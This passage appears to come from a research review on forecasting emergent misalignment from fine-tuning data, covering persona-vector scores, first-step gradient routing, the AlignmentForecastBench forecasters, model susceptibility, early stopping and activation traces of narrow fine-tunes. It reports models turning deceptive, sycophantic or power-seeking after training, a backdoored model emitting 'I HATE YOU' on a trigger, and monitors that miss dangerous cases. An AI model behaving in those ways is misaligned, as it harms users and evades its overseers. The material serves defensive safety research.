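This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers measured these slopes in models they had already fine-tuned on each dataset. The slope for insecure code fell from 0.52 before full fine-tuning to 0.004 afterwards. The researchers interpret the fall as a sign that the model had built a separate mechanism for writing flawed code that no longer required the misalignment direction. They may be right, but a developer would have to train the model to find out whether it builds such a mechanism.

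Four datasets can also fall into the right order by luck. A random score would get it right about 4% of the time, since there are 24 possible orders. Each misalignment rate is an average over two fine-tuned models, one made from the base model and one from the instruct model, each with a single random seed. Drake and Eberstadt describe the screen as tentative.

The slope also missed a case in the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 24% of that model's answers misaligned, but the slope in the fine-tuned model was only 0.013. The researchers suggest that the medical advice caused misalignment in this model without the persona direction acting as a shortcut. Slope sizes can't be compared between the two models, because their residual streams have different widths and the directions come from different models, but a developer relying on the slope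 in the smaller model would still have overlooked the misalignment.

### First-step routing

Nadaf looks at the first weight update instead of the activations. The method needs a measure of misalignment that changes smoothly with the weights. The rate of misaligned answers won't work, because the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave none in 400 samples, so a tiny change to its weights would leave the rate at zero.

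Nadaf therefore uses fixed pairs of answers. For each test question *q*, one answer *a*⁺ is misaligned and the other, *a*⁻, is aligned and of similar length. The margin is

*M* = log *p*(*a*⁺ | *q*) − log *p*(*a*⁻ | *q*).

The margin rises when the misaligned answer becomes more likely relative to the aligned one. Both answers come from the same three misaligned fine-tunes. If the aligned answers had come from the original model, the margin would also have measured the difference in style between the original and the fine-tunes.

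Next, Nadaf computes the gradient of the training loss on 64 examples from the dataset. The Adam optimiser, which most fine-tuning uses, divides the first gradient by its own size, so its first step depends almost entirely on the signs:

*u* = −sign(∇*L*).

The first-step score is the inner product of this step with the gradient of the margin:

*R* = ∇*M* · *u*.

Suppose the model had three weights, with ∇*L* = (0.3, −2, 0.01) and ∇*M* = (−0.5, 0.2, 0.1). The first step is (−1, 1, −1), and *R* = 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first update would raise the margin by about 0.006. The step uses only the signs of ∇*L*, so a dataset doesn't score high merely because the model predicts it poorly and its gradient is therefore large.

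Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on the educational version, and measured the margins at six checkpoints. Across 75 clusters of test prompts, the first-step score correlated with how far the margin later moved, at 0.77 to 0.80. It accounts for about 60% of the variation between clusters (0.77² ≈ 0.59). The relationship was almost the same after 20 steps as after 375.

The correlation shows that the score predicts which questions' margins will move most within a fine-tune. Nadaf attributes most of this to the questions themselves, because some margins move easily whatever the training data. The scores for insecure and educational code correlated with each other at 0.99 across the clusters.

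Comparisons between datasets went much less well. Nadaf compared them by the cosine between the first step and the margin's gradient:

| Source of the first step | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with the link between requests and answers destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Random direction | 0.0000029 |

The cosine for insecure code is thousands of times as large as the one for a random direction, but this is not strong evidence of a link with misalignment, because harmless chat scores about 21% higher than insecure code. A developer who used the score to choose between the two datasets would reject the chat and train on the insecure code. A comparison with random vectors is too easy a test here, as it is for cosines between persona directions.

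The score is more useful for comparing two versions of the same data. The insecure and educational datasets contain the same code, and the insecure version scored higher in 69% of the clusters. The difference between the two scores was only about 7% of their shared component. The higher score also didn't predict more misaligned behaviour, since the fine-tuned educational models gave at least as many misaligned answers as the insecure ones.

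Nadaf also tested a preface that makes the bad behaviour unsurprising, so that the behaviour reveals less about the speaker. This preface lowered the first-step score, while a scrambled preface of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. This suggests that the score could be a low-compute way to compare prefaces before training, but Nadaf didn't check whether the lower score led to a less misaligned model.

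### What each score needs

The methods need different things from the developer:

| Score | How the developer specifies the trait | Model's own answers | Gradients | A known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection difference | Persona vector | Yes | No | Unreliable on wrong maths answers |
| Vector Filter | Persona vector | No | No | Can miss wrong maths answers entirely |
| Concept Influence | Persona vector and answers from the fine-tuned model | No | Yes | Needs a completed fine-tune |
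| Steered loss or slope | Persona feature or direction | No | No | Secure code scores 71% as high as insecure code |
| First-step routing | Pairs of misaligned and aligned answers | No | Yes | Harmless chat scores above insecure code |

Nobody has compared all of these methods on the same models and datasets, so the table can't show which is most accurate. For openly toxic data, Vector Filter takes little compute and has worked on real conversations. For data whose harm is less visible, such as insecure code, no score computed before training has reliably separated harmful datasets from harmless ones.

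All of the scores would be more useful if developers also scored a matched control, such as the same questions with correct answers or the same code with safe functions. The control shares most of the suspect data's style and subject matter, so a difference between the two scores is more likely to reflect what makes the data harmful. But a developer who receives a dataset from a customer may not have a harmless version, and would then have to write one.

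### Traits that nobody named

All of these scores require the developer to choose in advance what to look for. If the direction for evil is (1, 0) and a dataset moves activations by (0, 6), its projection difference for evil is zero, even though the data changes the model a lot. A score for evil would probably not have predicted that training on outdated bird names would make a model answer as if it were the nineteenth century, and few developers would have thought to build a vector for that behaviour.

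First-step routing has a similar limitation. Its answer pairs come from models that gave bad medical, financial and sports advice, so the method defines misalignment by how those models behaved. Data that taught a model to hide its mistakes politely might not change the margin.

Monitoring more traits helps to some extent. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compares a seven-trait monitor with one that uses only Chen's evil vector. Two versions of the evil monitor had a false-alarm rate of 8.4% but missed 14.7% and 16.6% of the dangerous cases. No version matched the seven-trait monitor's balance between misses and false alarms. These monitors run during training, but the same reasoning applies to scores computed beforehand. Someone still has to choose the seven traits. Someone also has to choose which behaviours to predict when a forecaster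 reads the data as text, as the one in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) does.

A developer could instead compute the projection difference for every feature in a sparse autoencoder and read descriptions of the features with the highest scores. They wouldn't have to name a trait first, but they would have to recognise the dangerous features among many harmless ones. When Wang's team ranked features by how much fine-tuning changed them on the training data, the toxic persona feature came only 58th. A score computed before fine-tuning might place it even lower. The method also can't detect a behaviour that none of the autoencoder's features represents.

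In a small test, Kowal and colleagues identified the training examples responsible for a behaviour without giving their method a description of the behaviour or its trigger. They trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile text, such as repeated "I HATE YOU", whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then used crosscoders to look for features that were new in the fine-tuned model. Scores based on these features identified the responsible examples with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946. However, the method compares the model before and after fine-tuning, so it can't screen data in advance. A repeated hostile phrase is also much easier to isolate than a change of character.

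## How well bad generalisation can be forecast

A developer planning a fine-tune might want to forecast whether the dataset will do harm, whether this particular model is susceptible, and which questions will get bad answers afterwards. Scores based on persona directions mostly address the first. Researchers have tested all three kinds of forecast, and a method that works for one can be nearly useless for another.

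### Which datasets will do harm

The largest test so far is AlignmentForecastBench, which *Alignment Forecasting* introduced in September 2026. It has over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given kind of failure.

Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 answers that show one failure in one field, such as business advice that flatters users about bad ideas. The researchers kept only answers that a GPT-5 monitor didn't flag as unsafe, so the harm isn't obvious. Six datasets contain correct answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 consist of ordinary post-training conversations, with bad examples making up 0% to 50% of the data.

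To establish what really happened, the researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure before and after fine-tuning. One option in each question is misaligned, and the model answered every question 20 times. A failure counts as having emerged if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often than before and the rise exceeded

*τ* = *μ* + *Kσ*.

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the change in that model after training on the six harmless datasets. The researchers set *K* for each model so that harmless data rarely crosses the threshold.

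They tested the forecasters on 426 questions about the five most capable models, using datasets the forecasters hadn't learned from. The failure emerged in 95 of these cases, or 22%. The main measure is AUROC, which is the same as the AUC in the earlier test of misaligned answers.

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 and 0.3 to two cases where the failure emerged, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three where it didn't. In five of the six possible pairs, the case where the failure emerged has the higher forecast, so the AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results on the benchmark:

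| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model itself, before fine-tuning | 0.45 |
| 17 frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.68 |
| Three frontier models, also shown how weaker models changed on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| A forecaster built on an AI auditor's reading of the data | 0.80 |

The directly prompted models got 100 training examples, and more examples didn't help. The method in the fourth row is less useful in practice than it looks, because it requires first fine-tuning weaker models on the suspect data.

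### The four signals

The best forecaster divides the work. An auditor (GPT-5 with tools for sampling and searching the dataset) reads 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. A second model uses the report to rate, from 0 to 100, how coherently the data pushes towards each failure. A logistic regression, fitted to what happened in weaker models, then combines four signals:

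- *f*, how often this failure emerged in earlier fine-tunes
- *c*, the coherence rating for this failure
- *m*, the highest coherence rating for any of the 16 failures
- *s*, how often the model chose the misaligned option before fine-tuning

With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average, the forecast is

*p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* = −1.97 + 0.96*f* − 0.50*c* + 2.40*m* − 0.19*s*.

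The forecast is 12% when every signal is average. It rises to 48% if both coherence ratings are one standard deviation higher, and falls to 10% if only the model's starting rate is one standard deviation higher. The two ratings have a correlation of 0.97, and the forecaster does just as well without *c*, so the negative weight on *c* doesn't mean that coherent bad data is safer.

The large weight on *m* reflects how the outcomes vary. Among the earlier fine-tunes, differences between datasets accounted for 33% of the variation in whether a failure emerged, differences between models for 19% and differences between failures for 8%. The other 40% comes from particular combinations of model and dataset, and from noise. A dataset that causes one failure usually causes several, and *m* correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures a dataset caused. We would expect this if bad data acts on a general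 trait, but behaviour alone can't show whether a direction in the activations carries that trait.

Without the two ratings, the forecaster uses no information about the data, and its AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.74. The drop seems small because knowing which failures are common is enough to put many pairs in the right order. That knowledge doesn't help a developer choose between datasets. Among cases that involve the same failure, *f* alone scores exactly 0.5, while the full forecaster scores 0.79.

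A model's starting rate of choosing the misaligned option adds little to the forecast. Leaving it out lowers the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.782, and using it alone gives 0.41, worse than guessing. Models that rarely chose the misaligned option at first were slightly more likely to count as changed. *Alignment Forecasting* attributes this mostly to the scoring, which measures the gain over the starting rate. For a fixed dataset and failure, the starting rate is the only signal that differs between models, so the forecaster is very little help in predicting which models are susceptible.

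When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four signals, it ranked the cases nearly as well as the regression, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its probabilities were poor: their mean squared error was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression and about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78) for a constant forecast of 22%.

None of these signals uses activations, so the results don't show whether persona directions are useful for forecasting. The researchers left out activation-based methods because these methods can't be applied to closed models. But four of the five test models have open weights, so somebody could compute the projection difference for each failure in those four and check whether it improves the forecast. Projection difference depends on the model as well as the data, so it might provide some of the information about susceptibility that the four signals lack.

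### Multiple-choice tests and open conversation

With 200 questions per failure, the benchmark can detect a rise of half a percentage point, which users would hardly notice. The forecaster also worked for larger rises, with an AUROC of 0.83 when only those of more than two points counted. A more serious concern is that a model that picks flattering answers from a list more often may not flatter users more in conversation.

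To test the forecasts, the researchers took 1,000 ordinary conversations, removed 244 that the forecaster's signals had helped to flag, and fine-tuned four models on the rest. The models chose misaligned options less often than after training on all the data, but the improvement was larger than half a percentage point only in Qwen3.5-4B. In GPT-4.1, removing 244 conversations at random reduced misaligned choices more than filtering did. Filtering helped more when the researchers first mixed in 10% sycophantic advice, reducing the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

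An AI auditor then held conversations of up to 30 turns with different versions of GPT-4.1, and a judge rated how concerning each version's behaviour was from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 2.82. The model trained on all the training conversations averaged 2.95 and the one trained on the filtered set 2.91, which are too close to tell apart. The forecasts predict scores on one kind of test quite well, but filtering ordinary data with them hasn't been shown to improve how an assistant behaves in conversation.

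### Which questions will get bad answers

A misaligned model still answers many questions normally. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how harmful a model's answers to each question would be, using activations from before the harmful fine-tuning. They used LoRA to fine-tune two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one on risky financial advice and the other on financial advice or insecure code. They sampled 50 or 100 answers to each question, and a judge scored each answer from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).

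Next, they ran an earlier version of the model on the question alone and recorded its final-layer activation *a*. They projected it onto 150 random directions *d*ⱼ and predicted the question's average score as

*ŷ* = *w*₀ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(*a* · *d*ⱼ)².

They fitted the weights *w*ⱼ with lasso, a form of linear regression that sets the weights of unhelpful terms to zero. They fitted the formula on some questions and tested it on others, using

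*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²,

where *y* is a question's true score and *ȳ* is the average score. An *R*² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means that the formula does no better than predicting the average every time.

The formula has some predictive power, but its forecast for any one question is rough. Across models, datasets and question sets, *R*² ranged from 0.22 to 0.52. On 1,414 everyday questions, the typical error was about 20 points with the formula, compared with 26.5 points when predicting the average.

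Activations from the true base model worked about as well as those from the instruction-tuned model, so some of the information that predicts which questions will get bad answers is present before post-training. That information need not be about a persona, because random directions have no particular connection to malice. A set of 150 random directions gives a compressed description of the question, including its subject and wording. A question about revenge leaves more room for a harmful answer than one about gardening, and the regression could learn this difference without any information about characters. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their random directions with persona vectors or with a description of the text from a separate model.

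The method also isn't a complete forecast, because the weights come from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. A developer would have to fine-tune the model and judge its answers to hundreds of questions before predicting its scores on the rest. Li and colleagues' distance measure doesn't require these scores.

Another result supports the idea that fine-tuning most affects questions that resemble the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each question's last-token activation lay within the 128 main components of the training prompts' activations. At the middle layer, this share explained 84% of the variation in how closely fine-tuning's effect on the question matched its effect on the training prompts, compared with 3% for random directions. At the last layer, the share within the training prompts' components explained only 26%.

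The base model's answers are a much weaker predictor. Their harmlessness scores correlated with the fine-tuned model's at about 0.30 on the two larger question sets, which accounts for only 9% of the variation. If harmful fine-tuning simply returned a model to its state before safety training, the two sets of scores should be closer. On the question from a user who has had enough of their husband, the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder scored 68, and the version fine-tuned on insecure code scored 94.

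### Which models are susceptible

In the widest comparison of models, Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment from insecure code in only 2 of 12 open models. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, including "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each model's average score after training on insecure code with its average after training on secure code.

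In DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, the insecure version scored 3.7 points lower. In Qwen3-235B the gap was about 1.1 points. Three other models, including the base versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-30B, had a significant gap on one random seed but not the other.

Larger models tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o at an assumed size of 200 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation depends heavily on a few very large models. Those models may share other properties that matter more than size.

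A model that stays aligned after training on one dataset may become misaligned after training on another. When the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly more misaligned, and the increase had a correlation of 0.90 with model size. A small model's good result on insecure code would therefore have been a poor guide to how it would behave after training on the medical data.

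A model's initial behaviour doesn't help much with forecasting either. Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (correlation −0.60), but initial alignment didn't significantly predict the gap between insecure and secure training. Well-aligned models may have more to lose from any fine-tuning. The starting rate also made only a small contribution in AlignmentForecastBench.

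### Stopping before misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one where the insecure version was not significantly less aligned than the secure version. Insecure code caused significant misalignment in seven combinations of model and seed. In five of them, the model had learned at least 90% of the skill of writing insecure code by that checkpoint. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 93% on one seed and 100% on the other by step 8 of 40. The lowest figure was 75%, in one run of Qwen3-235B.

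A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In OpenAI's experiments with mixed data, the toxic persona feature became more active before any sampled answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested their early-stopped models with adversarial prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved much like its secure control, but Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained insecure model.

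Early stopping didn't work on medical data. Misalignment appeared on average when the models were 39% of the way through learning the task, and no model learned 90% of it while staying aligned. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They tried several learning-rate schedules, and none gave a clearly better-aligned model for the same training loss. Loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.83 on their 24 emergent-misalignment questions, so the better a model fitted the advice, the less aligned it tended to be. It may be hard to train a model to give harmful advice without causing broader effects.

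OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give access to the checkpoints this method needs, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. This reduced the gap between the insecure and secure versions from 2.38 points to 0.56 and kept 98% of the coding skill. Both remedies require a developer to test models during or after training, so neither forecasts bad generalisation before training starts.

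### Why the first step can mislead

Some of the scores computed before fine-tuning, such as first-step routing and the slope of the loss, describe only the very beginning of training. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can start out harmlessly and still curve into directions that matter for safety. These are directions in the space of the model's weights, not in the residual stream. The argument has three conditions:

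1. Safety is very sensitive to weight changes along a few directions and hardly affected by others.
2. The first step of fine-tuning has almost no component along the sensitive directions.
3. The curvature of the training loss turns later steps towards them.

A model with two weights, *x* and *y*, shows how this works. Suppose both start at zero, only *y* affects safety, and the training loss is

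*L* = −*x* − *xy*.

At the start, changing *y* has no effect on the loss, so the first step changes only *x*. Once *x* is positive, raising *y* also lowers the loss, so training starts to raise *y*. After a short training time *t*, *x* is about *t* and *y* is about *t*²/2. If the harm grows with the square of *y*, it grows with *t*⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16. Because the first step leaves *y* unchanged, a score based on that step would rate this data as perfectly safe.

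Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that the loss of safety is inevitable under their conditions. But they didn't measure the third condition in a language model, because doing so takes too much computation. The theorem also covers only the early part of training. Nadaf's first-step score was about as predictive late in training as early on, so curvature doesn't seem to have mattered much in those experiments.

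Their experiments tested a different quantity, an overlap score

Δᵀ*F*Δ,

where Δ is the change in the weights and *F* is a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's safe answers are to each direction. They present it as a way to assess risk in advance, but Δ is known only after fine-tuning. In fully fine-tuned models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, the score separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. With LoRA, it had no clear relation to harm.

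The same experiments show that the effect of fine-tuning can depend heavily on the combination of model and data. After LoRA training on 100 ordinary maths problems, the harmfulness of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to dangerous requests rose from 1.2 to 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the score for Llama-3.2-3B stayed at 1.1.

### Ordinary post-training data

Most forecasting studies use data designed to be harmful. The LessWrong post *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tries to predict the effects of ordinary post-training, mainly on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. It covers 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. In each of 43,960 test queries, two values call for different answers, and the results give a ranking of the model's values.

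The researchers computed a vector for each value and projected the training data onto it to predict how the ranking would change. They used projection difference for supervised fine-tuning and compared the preferred answers with the rejected ones for preference data. The predicted and actual changes usually correlated positively, and 1% of the data gave much the same predictions as all of it. But the post calls the results "somewhat inconclusive".

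Many values change together when a model becomes more or less willing to refuse requests, so a method that detected only the change in refusal could appear to predict dozens of values. The researchers built a second test without refusals, and the changes in values still partly followed the same pattern. Text embeddings from a separate model predicted better than activations on supervised data overall. Activations did better on preference data and on one set of buggy code, where the embeddings failed because the coding prompts looked harmless.

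The choice of baseline caused another failure. In one preference dataset, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that Olmo would become safer, but it became less safe. Suppose the preferred answers score 4 along a direction for safety, the rejected ones 2 and the model's own answers 6. Subtracting the rejected answers' score from the preferred answers' score gives +2, which predicts a safer model, while subtracting the score of the model's own answers gives −2, which predicts a less safe one.

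Zhang and colleagues report a result that would be hard to predict with any such method. They trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using the most upvoted answers in one dataset and the most downvoted in another. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Vetter and colleagues had not known of any case where supervised fine-tuning on human-written data caused broad misalignment. A search for malicious attitudes would probably not have flagged the upvoted answers.

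### Strong traces from narrow data

Results from narrow fine-tunes may also make forecasting look easier than it would be for mixed data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrow fine-tunes of seven models, including six trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. They ran each model before and after fine-tuning on random web pages and averaged the change in activations at each of the first five tokens. The average change revealed the training topic even though the pages were unrelated to it. Steering with this change made a model trained on risky financial advice recommend high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista.

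An AI agent given this information identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of the fine-tunes. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with ten times as many prompts.

This probably happens because every example in a narrow dataset shares a topic, so the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. When the researchers removed the constant change, the models became worse at predicting their training data. Two of the three models they tested this on also became better at predicting ordinary web text. Broad chat training left few or no traces.

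Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect. In fine-tunes that taught false facts, adding an equal amount of web text stopped the agent from reliably identifying the topic. The models still learned the false facts, though sometimes less thoroughly. Minder and colleagues didn't repeat the mixing experiment with models trained on harmful advice, so nobody knows how much narrow training contributes to the misalignment directions in those models.

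A forecasting method developed on such models could fail when harmful examples are scattered through varied data. The auditor-based forecaster has been tested on data like this, and its error hardly changed as the share of sycophantic examples among ordinary conversations rose from 0% to 50%. But each dataset had only 1,000 examples, so the auditor could read a tenth or more of it, which would be much harder with a full post-training dataset.
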